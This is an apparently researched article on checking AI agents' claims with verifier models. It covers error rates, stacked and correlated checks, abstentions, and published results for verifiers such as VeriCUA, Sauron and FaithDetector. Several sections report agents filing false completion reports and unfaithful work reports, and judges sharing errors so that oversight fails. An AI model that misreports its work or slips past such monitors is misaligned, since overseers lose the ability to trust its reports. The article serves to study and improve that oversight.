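If several independent checks reject the same claim, their likelihood ratios multiply. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) uses this to calculate how many positive results in a row a medical screening test needs to reach a given precision. By the same method, the airline would need four independent rejections to reach 95% precision at a 2% base rate. Three rejections give odds of about 10 to 1 that the claim is false (8³/49), and four give about 84 to 1 (8⁴/49). But only 41% of false claims (0.8⁴) would fail all four checks.

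### What a second check gains and loses

It takes less work to run a second check only on the claims that the first one rejects. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) analyze this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its rules and an automatic scorer decides which attempts worked. Their own software had reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

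In one example, 5% of attempts succeed, and the scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so only 14% of its flags are correct. A judge then reviews the flagged attempts. If its errors are independent of the scorer's, it confirms 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false alarms. The likelihood ratios, 3 for the scorer and 8.5 for the judge, multiply to 25.5, and 57% of the flags the judge confirms are correct.

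The same arithmetic applies to an agent's claims, with a false claim in place of a successful attack. For 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, the expected numbers are:

| Rule | False claims rejected | False claims missed | True claims rejected | Precision of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |
| Reject if scorer and judge both reject | 38.25 | 11.75 | 28.5 | 57% |
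| Reject if either one rejects | 49.25 | 0.75 | 351.5 | 12% |

The judge removes 90% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of missed false claims. A claim must now fail both checks to be rejected, so the share of false claims caught falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%. The judge reviews only the claims that the scorer rejected, so it can't catch the five false claims that the scorer accepted. Letting either check reject a claim would catch nearly all the false ones, but it would also produce even more false alarms.

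By Noumi and colleagues' own rates, the number of findings for people to review falls nearly fivefold, from 330 to about 67, while precision rises about fourfold. They describe the reduction in findings as fourfold.

All these numbers are predicted from assumed error rates. Noumi and colleagues have not measured precision on their own platform, which still uses a simple rule-based scorer in place of the judge. In an experiment with another security agent, *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) found a smaller difference on one target. Median precision was 0.44 and 0.50 in the two versions with a verifier, and 0.40 and 0.31 in the two without.

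### When the judge repeats the scorer's mistakes

The jump to 57% depends on the scorer and the judge making independent errors. If they are the same model with different prompts, a refusal that misleads one may also mislead the other. Noumi and colleagues represent this with a parameter ρ, from 0 to 1, which measures how often the judge behaves like the scorer instead of judging independently on cases the scorer got wrong. They say that at ρ = 1 the judge's likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so its verdict adds no information.

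They give no formula for the values in between. A simple one with the same endpoints has the judge copy the scorer's rejection with probability ρ, whether the claim is true or false, and otherwise judge independently. Its likelihood ratio is then

(ρ + 0.85(1 − ρ)) / (ρ + 0.10(1 − ρ)).

If the judge copied only the scorer's mistakes, the ratio would end at 0.85 instead of 1, and the judge's confirmation would be slightly worse than no information.

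| ρ | Judge's likelihood ratio | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Precision of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 38.25 | 28.5 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 39.6 | 79.8 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 42.3 | 182.4 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 285 | 14% |

A judge that copies the scorer only one time in five loses more than half of the gain in precision, because copying affects the many true claims that the scorer wrongly rejected. An independent judge would have cleared 90% of those claims.

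Repeated acceptances are also weaker evidence when the checks share mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a system that returns an answer only if every check accepts it. In one example, half of the answers are correct, and each check accepts all the correct ones and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. With five independent checks, 99.8% of the returned answers would be correct. If any two checks' verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be correct, which makes the share of wrong answers about 20 times as high. The wrong answers that get past the early checks are mostly those that this kind of check has trouble catching, so later checks remove fewer of them. If 10% of the wrong answers are impossible for any of the checks to catch, adding more checks cannot raise the share of returned answers that are correct above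 91%.

Adding more checks can make the returned answers less accurate. When Han lets the checks reject correct answers too, accepting 67% of them on average, the share of returned answers that are correct peaks at 79% with five checks and falls to 62% with 20. By then, the checks are removing correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

Noumi and colleagues recommend a second check that uses a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. Balayla similarly prefers a different medical test to repeating the same one. If a model rejects a refund because it misread the booking date, querying the payment company's records is more likely to reveal the mistake than rereading the booking.

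### How to count claims that the referee couldn't check

These calculations assume that the referee always reaches a verdict. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and the referee abstains on 40 of the false claims and 80 of the true ones. Among the claims it does check, it catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, as before. Its published error rates depend on how the abstentions count:

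| Abstentions count as | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Precision of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 72 of 200 (36%) | 72 of 800 (9%) | 64% |
| Rejections | 32 of 200 (16%) | 152 of 800 (19%) | 52.5% |
| Errors | 72 of 200 (36%) | 152 of 800 (19%) | 46% |
| A separate result | 32 of 160 (20%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 64% |

Counting abstentions as acceptances increases false acceptances and makes false alarms look rarer. Counting them as rejections does the reverse. The effect can be large in medical tests. In studies covered by *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test*, between 2% and 30% of blood samples gave unclear results. Regrouping these changed the share of immune people a test correctly identified by up to 35.3 percentage points, and the share of non-immune people it correctly identified by up to 36.5.

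The separate count also has a weakness, because it covers only the claims the referee could check. A referee that rejected one obviously false claim and abstained on the other 999 would have a precision of 100%. Precision should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of claims that received a verdict. Coverage here is 88% overall, but 80% for false claims and 90% for true ones.

That difference matters if abstentions later count as acceptances. Noumi and colleagues show that counting them this way multiplies the likelihood ratio of a rejection by (1 − *u*₁) / (1 − *u*₀), where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the shares of false and true claims that the referee can't check. In this example the factor is 0.8/0.9, which reduces the ratio from 8 to 7.1.

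PyRIT, a red-teaming tool, had this problem because it recorded an attack as failed when it couldn't score it. Providers often block a response because it is harmful, so the unscored attacks probably include some of the most successful ones. Something similar could happen if an agent damaged the refunds database, because the damage would also stop the referee from checking the agent's claims.

Leaving out difficult cases can also make a referee look more accurate than it is. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that excluding borderline patients can inflate a medical test's accuracy, because the remaining patients are clearly healthy or clearly ill. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting unclear results separately and counting them as errors when calculating accuracy, as in the third row of the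 table. Stahlmann and colleagues cite evidence that counting unclear results as errors also biases estimates, so it is better to treat the resulting error rates as a worst case.

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI verifiers and also reports coverage. It calculates the share of correct verdicts for each type of case, counting missing verdicts as wrong, and averages those shares. The airline's referee would score 72.5% by this measure, compared with 85% on the claims it checked.

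It also helps to know why a referee abstained. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) separates claims that nobody has specified a test for from claims that have a test but too little evidence to decide it. More data may settle the claims that have a test, but the others need someone to define what would count as success.

The system's error rates also depend on what happens after the referee abstains. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a declined case goes to another decision maker, what matters is the whole system's result. If airline staff checked the 120 undecided claims and got them all right, the combined system would accept 16% of the false claims and reject 9% of the true ones, the lowest figure in each column of the table. This works only if the referee abstains when it should, and the same paper cites evidence that large models often answer without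 enough information.

### How many false alarms are worth the trouble?

Rejections that are right only 14% of the time may still be worth acting on. With the reliable agent, reviewing all 114 rejected claims catches 16 false ones, and the other 98 reviews are needless. Reviewing them all is worthwhile if missing a false claim is more than 98/16, or about six, times as bad as a needless review.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, given the base rate and the referee's evidence. If a missed false claim costs *M* and a needless review costs *R*, a review is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which means

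*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If missing a false claim is as bad as reviewing a true one, staff should review claims that are more likely false than true. If missing a false claim is nine times as bad, they should review any claim with at least a 10% chance of being false.

Many referees give each claim a score, and the airline can choose how suspicious a claim must look before the referee rejects it. The next table shows three invented settings for one referee, again with 1,000 claims of which 20 are false. The last three columns total the harm from both kinds of mistake, counting one needless review as one unit.

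| Setting | False claims missed | True claims rejected | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 60%, wrongly rejects 2%) | 8 | 19.6 | **59.6** | 419.6 | 819.6 |
| Middle (catches 80%, wrongly rejects 10%) | 4 | 98 | 118 | **298** | 498 |
| Suspicious (catches 95%, wrongly rejects 30%) | 1 | 294 | 299 | 344 | **394** |

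The cautious setting has the highest precision for rejections (38%) and the suspicious one the lowest (6%), yet each costs the least at some cost ratio. Choosing the setting with the highest precision would be a mistake if a missed refund led to a lawsuit.

By Noumi and colleagues' rates, adding an independent judge prevents 256.5 needless reviews per 1,000 claims but lets 6.75 more false claims through. Ignoring the cost of running the judge, adding it is worthwhile only if missing a false claim is less than 38 times as bad as a needless review.

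These calculations also assume that staff recognize every false claim they review. If Axelsson is right that people learn to ignore frequent false alarms, staff will catch fewer. If they overlooked half of the 16 false claims among the 114 rejections, the reviews would be worthwhile only if a missed false claim did about 12 times as much harm as a needless review, instead of six times.

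## What precision and false-positive rates have been measured?

Few studies publish the error rates needed for these calculations. *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, for example, mostly reports how often its referee picked a successful run from several attempts, which doesn't give a false-positive rate. Five other studies from 2026 come closer to reporting the needed rates. Sun and colleagues test VeriCUA, and *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tests Sauron; both are referees that inspect what the agent left behind. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, compare the same judge models with and without access to the agent's environment. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* tests a verifier that screens the security flaws an agent reports. Yang and colleagues test a detector of false or unsupported statements in coding agents' work reports.

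These studies differ in what they judge and how they count:

| Study | What gets a verdict | Positive class | Share failed or false | Who or what supplied the correct answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (VeriCUA) | A whole run | Success | 55% to 76% | The benchmarks' scoring programs | Count as rejections |
| *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sauron) | One requirement of a task | Requirement not met | About 30% | Two people, with a third settling disagreements | Count as errors |
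| Shi and colleagues | A run, or one item in a search answer | Success | About half | Programs and people, plus a vote of six models for some searches | Pass or fail only |
| *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* | One reported flaw | A real flaw | 43% with the full system | A model | Each flaw is kept or dropped |
| Yang and colleagues | A whole work report | Average over both classes | 37% | One author, checked by another | Faithful or unfaithful only |

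### VeriCUA on live systems

VeriCUA first looks at which apps, folders and databases the system has, then lists the task's requirements. Where possible, it checks each mandatory requirement in two different places.

VeriCUA needs less evidence to confirm a requirement than to refute it. One confirmation is enough if it comes from something lasting, such as a file or a database. The current screen can only support such evidence, because it may show text that the agent never saved. VeriCUA marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks count against it, which protects an honest agent when one search looks in the wrong folder. VeriCUA passes a run if every mandatory requirement is confirmed, fails it if any is marked unmet, and otherwise abstains.

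Sun and colleagues tested it on AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). They compared it with two simpler checkers. One was a model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model wrote for the task and ran once, with full access to the device. All the checkers used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Environment | Checker | Precision of an acceptance | Successful runs accepted (recall) | Failed runs accepted (false-positive rate) | Runs decided |
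|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
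| | Generated script | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

VeriCUA accepted the fewest failed runs in all three environments. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard, it accepted fewer successful runs than the generated script, mainly because it abstained on many of them.

The AndroidWorld false-positive rates don't quite match the precision, recall and accuracy figures. Those figures imply 33 successful and 41 failed runs, with VeriCUA accepting 3 of the failed runs, the screenshot judge 6 and the script 8, for false-positive rates of 7.3%, 14.6% and 19.5%. The ranking stays the same, but a difference of three runs between VeriCUA and the screenshot judge could easily be chance. The OSWorld result is more convincing because VeriCUA accepted 28 of 201 failed runs and the screenshot judge accepted 56.

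Some of those 28 may not be mistakes. Sun and colleagues count about 18 of them as runs that OSWorld's own program wrongly failed. Correcting those labels would raise the precision of VeriCUA's acceptances from 80% to about 93%. But the correction covers only runs where VeriCUA disagreed with the benchmark, so it can only improve VeriCUA's score. It might also raise the other checkers' scores.

In another AndroidWorld test, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs and accepted 19 of the 33 successful ones when it could see only the screen. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and accepted 29 of the 33. It accepted three failed runs in each case, so in this test the extra access helped it confirm successful runs but didn't reduce false acceptances.

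False success is harder to detect than failure in general, because some failed agents stop without claiming anything. Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of agents' false completion reports, more than either alternative. A VeriCUA check used about 39,200 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took 97 seconds in the first AndroidWorld test, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script.

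### What would VeriCUA's false alarms look like?

The published rates don't directly show how often a rejection is right, which someone investigating rejected runs needs to know. I calculated the numbers below from the published percentages.

 

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA did not accept 42 of the 74 runs, and 38 of those 42 had failed. If abstentions count as rejections, about 90% of its rejections were correct, and it wrongly rejected 4 of the 33 successful runs (12%). That precision depends on how often the agent succeeds, which was 45% of the time here. If the agent succeeded 95% of the time and VeriCUA's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 29%.

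All four of the false alarms were abstentions, though. VeriCUA gave a verdict on 61 runs and was right on 58. Its three errors were the failed runs it accepted, so none of its explicit rejections was wrong. The same calculation for the other environments gives:

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejections that were right | 29 of 29 | About 136 of 140 | 85 of 88 |
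| Abstentions on runs that had succeeded | 4 of 13 | About 42 of 79 | 13 of 50 |
| Precision of a rejection, abstentions counted as rejections | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| Precision of a rejection, abstentions kept separate | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The generated script's rejections are slightly more precise than VeriCUA's on OSWorld (81%) and ScienceBoard (90%) when abstentions count as rejections, but VeriCUA's are clearly more precise when abstentions are kept separate.

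The distinction between rejecting a run and abstaining matters more when the agent is reliable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs fail. At the AndroidWorld rates, VeriCUA would reject about 35 failed runs and no successful ones. It would abstain on about 126 runs, of which 115 had succeeded. Staff could investigate the 35 rejections first and give the abstentions a check that takes less effort.

But 33 successful runs are too few to rule out explicit false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, which would reduce the precision of explicit rejections to about 30% for this reliable agent. For the same agent, the OSWorld rates would give a precision of 59% and the ScienceBoard rates 32%.

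### How much does access to the environment help?

VeriCUA can also examine recordings of finished runs, which contain the agent's actions and screenshots but not the live system. Its advantage is much smaller on these recordings. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 runs labeled by people, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. VeriCUA beat the single call to its own model on the 284 hardest runs (70.4% against 57.0%), but it used at least 345,000 tokens per recording.

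More thorough reading made rejections more reliable. The model's initial judgment that an OSReward run had failed was right in 524 of 625 cases (84%). When VeriCUA's further examination also ended in a rejection, the rejection was right in 166 of 179 cases (93%). But these 179 rejections left out most of the runs initially judged to have failed.

Shi and colleagues test the value of access more directly by having the same model judge with and without it. Their benchmark has 516 runs in which agents searched the web, changed files or databases, or edited office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, they repeat the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state, which the judge can then inspect. The table combines some of their task groups, weighted by the number of runs:

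| Task | Judge model | Failures accepted without access | Failures accepted with access | Successes rejected without access | Successes rejected with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | GPT-5-mini | 28% | 16% | 53% | 27% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 18% | 38% | 20% |
| Files and databases | GPT-5-mini | 44% | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 52% | 22% | 8% |
| Searches that need several steps | GPT-5-mini | 39% | 37% | 38% | 28% |
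| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

Access mostly reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but it reduced wrong rejections more. With access to the files and databases, DeepSeek still accepted about half of the failed runs. On the multi-step searches, access made it much more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones.

The study's headline measure, F1, does not show this pattern. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. With access, average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek. But an F1 of about 60 without access is not high when nearly half of the runs succeed. On the file tasks, a judge that accepted every run would score 62, slightly more than either model scored on those tasks without access.

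When DeepSeek had access, most of its errors came from misreading tool output or reasoning badly about correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found seven pairs of duplicates and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but passed the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

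The benefit also depends on the model and the agent framework it runs in. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from about 70 to 63 when it gained access. In a different framework, GPT-5-mini did worse on broad searches with access than without it. Gemini 3 Pro without access had a higher average F1 (75.1) than GPT-5-mini with it.

### Sauron's results on separate requirements

Sauron judges each requirement of a task instead of the whole run. It accepts a verdict only if the verdict is supported by findings that Sauron has checked against their sources.

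*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tests independent re-querying on 100 runs by a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. The assistant worked with simulated personal data on requests such as "audit my subscriptions". The runs have 2,586 requirements in total. Each verifier in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol. I calculated the share of met requirements that each verifier rejected by assuming that exactly 30% of all requirements were unmet.

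| Verifier | What it examines besides the agent's final message | Precision of a rejection | Unmet requirements rejected | Met requirements rejected | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 94% | 97% | 2% | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 90% | 94% | 4% | $388 |
| Archipelago | Files the agent changed | 92% | 92% | 4% | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and transcript | 38% | 86% | 60% | $235 |
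| Autorubric | Nothing | 53% | 83% | 31% | $76 |

Autorubric, which relies on the agent's own account, produced many false positives and false negatives. But Agent-as-a-Judge did worse with access to everything, so access alone doesn't make a verifier accurate.

Sauron outperforms Gandalf mainly on process requirements, which concern how the agent reached its result, such as whether it consulted a bank account before reporting a total. Averaged over eight models, Sauron's F1 on the 411 process requirements was 0.94, against 0.87 for Gandalf. Gandalf doesn't see the transcript, which is often the only record of such steps. On the 2,175 outcome requirements, which concern the result itself, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, Sauron's F1 was 0.93 and Gandalf's was 0.92.

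In a separate test on 860 cases, removing Sauron's access to the transcript lowered its F1 by 0.15. Removing the check of each finding lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

Sauron's 2% false-alarm rate is not comparable with VeriCUA's 12% because it is measured per requirement, and an average run in Sauron's test has 26 requirements. If Sauron's errors were independent, about 47% of runs that met all 26 would get at least one false alarm. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same runs, but it would still be well above 2%.

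Most of Sauron's errors were disagreements about how to interpret a requirement's wording. It differed from the human labels on 65 requirements, and in 48 of them it read the requirement more strictly. For example, one requirement was to give the next billing date, May 22, 2026. Sauron rejected a report that gave "May 22" without the year, while the annotators accepted it. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

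Checking all 100 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, cost $7.80 instead of $298, but errors rose from 65 to 131.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers can also plant errors so they know the right verdict in advance. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does this with 637 pairs, each containing a faulty and a clean version of a case. Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty versions and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean ones.

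In one kind of planted fault, the transcript contains a value that a tool reported, but the researchers removed that value from the final state. This resembles the contract edit that never reached the disk. Sauron caught every such fault without a false alarm. Gandalf and Autorubric, even with the full transcript, flagged the clean versions slightly more often than the faulty ones.

These tests are probably easier than ordinary work because the researchers left out cases with ambiguous evidence, and each verdict concerned one requirement aimed at the planted fault. They also didn't test agents trained to fool Sauron.

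Sauron found a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. TRAIL is a collection of 148 recorded runs in which people marked 841 errors. In its 117 general-assistant runs, Sauron found an average of 73% of the marked places, and 44% with the right type of error. In the 31 software runs, it found 43% of the places, and 10% with the right type. The task was also harder, because Sauron had no access to the final state and had to look for 21 types of error, so the drop from 97% can't all be due to the difference between planted and real errors. Checking the TRAIL runs cost $841, about twice as much as the alternatives, which found fewer errors.

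### Screening reported security flaws

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, an agent tests a deliberately insecure website and reports the flaws it finds. A second model compares each reported flaw with the evidence the agent captured, and the system drops any flaw the second model rejects. This is a weaker check than attacking the website again, because the second model depends on what the agent recorded.

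The study compared ten runs of the agent with the verification stage and ten without it, using a design and statistical tests that were fixed in advance. A model labeled each reported flaw as true or false. By those labels, median precision was 47% with the stage and 35% without it, so even with the stage, most of the flaws in a typical final report were labeled false. The stage dropped a median of two flaws per run.

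A second experiment with 40 runs measured the effect of the verifier separately from that of the fixed rules that act on its verdicts. The rules alone dropped no false flaws. With the verifier added, the system kept 76 of 81 real flaws but dropped only 23% of the false ones. I calculate from the published counts that it dropped 14 of 62 false flaws and 5 real ones, so 74% of its rejections were correct.

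The study had also set a target of keeping at least 90% of the real flaws. The system kept 94%, but the sample was too small to rule out a true share as low as 87.5%, so the system missed the target. One of the five lost flaws was a working account takeover. It was lost because the system had hidden a sensitive part of the evidence, so the verifier could no longer find the quotation it needed.

The study registered a human review as its independent check of these labels, but the review was still pending at publication. The labels came from a model in the same family as the agent. In an earlier pilot, the grader wrongly marked some flaws false because it saw only a summary of each flaw's evidence and the proof was stored elsewhere. This error briefly made the full system look like the worst version tested.

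### Screening work reports

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The 37% is a share of reports, not of individual claims, and one report can contain many claims. An unfaithful claim may also be true, because the label covers statements that go further than the records support.

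FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to compare the claims in a report with the record of the work that preceded it. It looks for patterns found in an earlier set of problems that agents had admitted. In the baseline, the same model had the same records but was only asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. On 419 reports, FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, about 13 percentage points above the baseline.

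Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, so it doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. If 37% of the 419 reports were unfaithful, the score would be consistent with either about 28 false alarms and no misses or about 26 misses and no false alarms. The precision of an "unfaithful" verdict could therefore be from about 85% to 100%, and the false-alarm rate from zero to 11%.

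FaithDetector is also given only the kind of record that the annotators used to label the reports. Its score measures how well its judgments of what the record supports match the annotators' judgments.

The study also gives some idea of how much work a missed error creates. When a user challenged an unfaithful claim and the agent admitted the problem, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These averages exclude users' reading and thinking time, and any harm from false claims that nobody noticed.

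## When is the second check not independent of the first?

A referee that is right about 90% of claims can still miss nearly all of an agent's false claims if both make errors on the same claims. Two checks are independent when an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates. If an agent and a referee each miscalculate 10% of refunds and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 1% of refunds. If they make the same mistakes on the same refunds, both are wrong on 10%, and the referee catches none of the agent's errors.

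This can happen even if neither sees the other's work. Suppose that 90% of refunds are simple and 10% are complicated, and that the agent and the referee each err on 2% of the simple ones and 52% of the complicated ones. Each is wrong 7% of the time, so independence would predict that both are wrong on about 0.5% of refunds. The actual share is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.52², or 2.7%, because their errors collect in the same hard cases. More generally, if θ is the chance that a checker errs on a particular claim,

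chance that both are wrong = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every claim is equally hard.

### Programs written separately can fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two universities. The students worked from the same specification without communicating, and each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output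 bits differed from those of a reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one of them failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had studied.

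Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misstated what it did. Jones (2026), in the mailing-list thread *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, draws a parallel with psychology studies criticized for relying on American undergraduates. Students with similar training may well share more mistakes than professionals do, but this only casts doubt on the size of the effect and doesn't justify assuming independence. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of life-critical software.

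*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

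The published counts imply that nearly all of this overlap came from one group of 18 programs that failed on the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues found that most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Under the specification, a program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs measured the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

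Voting still reduced errors: across all possible groups of three programs, the majority was wrong on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about 0.3. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 average 173. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from outvoting that program.

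### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Suppose the fare rules deduct a $50 service charge from every refund, in a clause that language models tend to miss. The agent pays $686 instead of $636. A referee built on the same model also calculates $686 and accepts the claim. A referee built on another company's model helps only if that model applies the clause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

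Using models from different companies helped less than one might hope. In the larger collection, estimated agreement, from a regression, is about 40% for a typical pair with different developers and architectures, and about 54% for a pair that shares both. Even 40% is three times the chance level. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

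When a model judges other models, its own mistakes predictably bias its ratings. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer:

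similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Correcting for it matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions.

Nine judge models then graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The study can't establish that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

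More recent studies measure how much a panel of judges loses. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging their votes reduces noise as much as averaging

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5.

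An average can hide unanimous errors, which matter most to a user who trusts a unanimous verdict. In the first of these studies, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of these unanimous errors came from overuse of the label "contradiction". A panel that overused this label when comparing an agent's claims with documents could produce unanimous false alarms.

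*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. These figures are harder to interpret because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. When something unlikely happens, forecasters who reason separately and well will all be wrong in the same direction.

#### Do better models share more mistakes?

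Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. If this pattern continues, agents will make fewer mistakes, but a second model checking their claims will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems and compared which tests each solution failed. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but different solutions by the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests.

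The results may differ because the tasks do. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and an error in the answer key would make accurate models appear to share a mistake, since they would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Code can fail in many more ways. Claims about refunds seem more like code in this respect, but neither kind of study tested a referee that checks an agent's report.

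### When both checks use the same evidence

Two quite different models can also make the same mistake because they read the same bad record. Suppose the new flight costs $461, but an employee typed $416 into the fares table. The agent subtracts $416 from the $1,102 the customer paid and refunds $686. The referee runs its own query on the same table, finds $416 and accepts the refund, although the customer should have received $641.

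*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The agent or tool responsible for verification often passed bad work, and the study labelled 44 of the runs "incorrect verification". Some verifiers accepted an invented fact, some repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, and some checked a solution to the wrong task because another agent had garbled the request.

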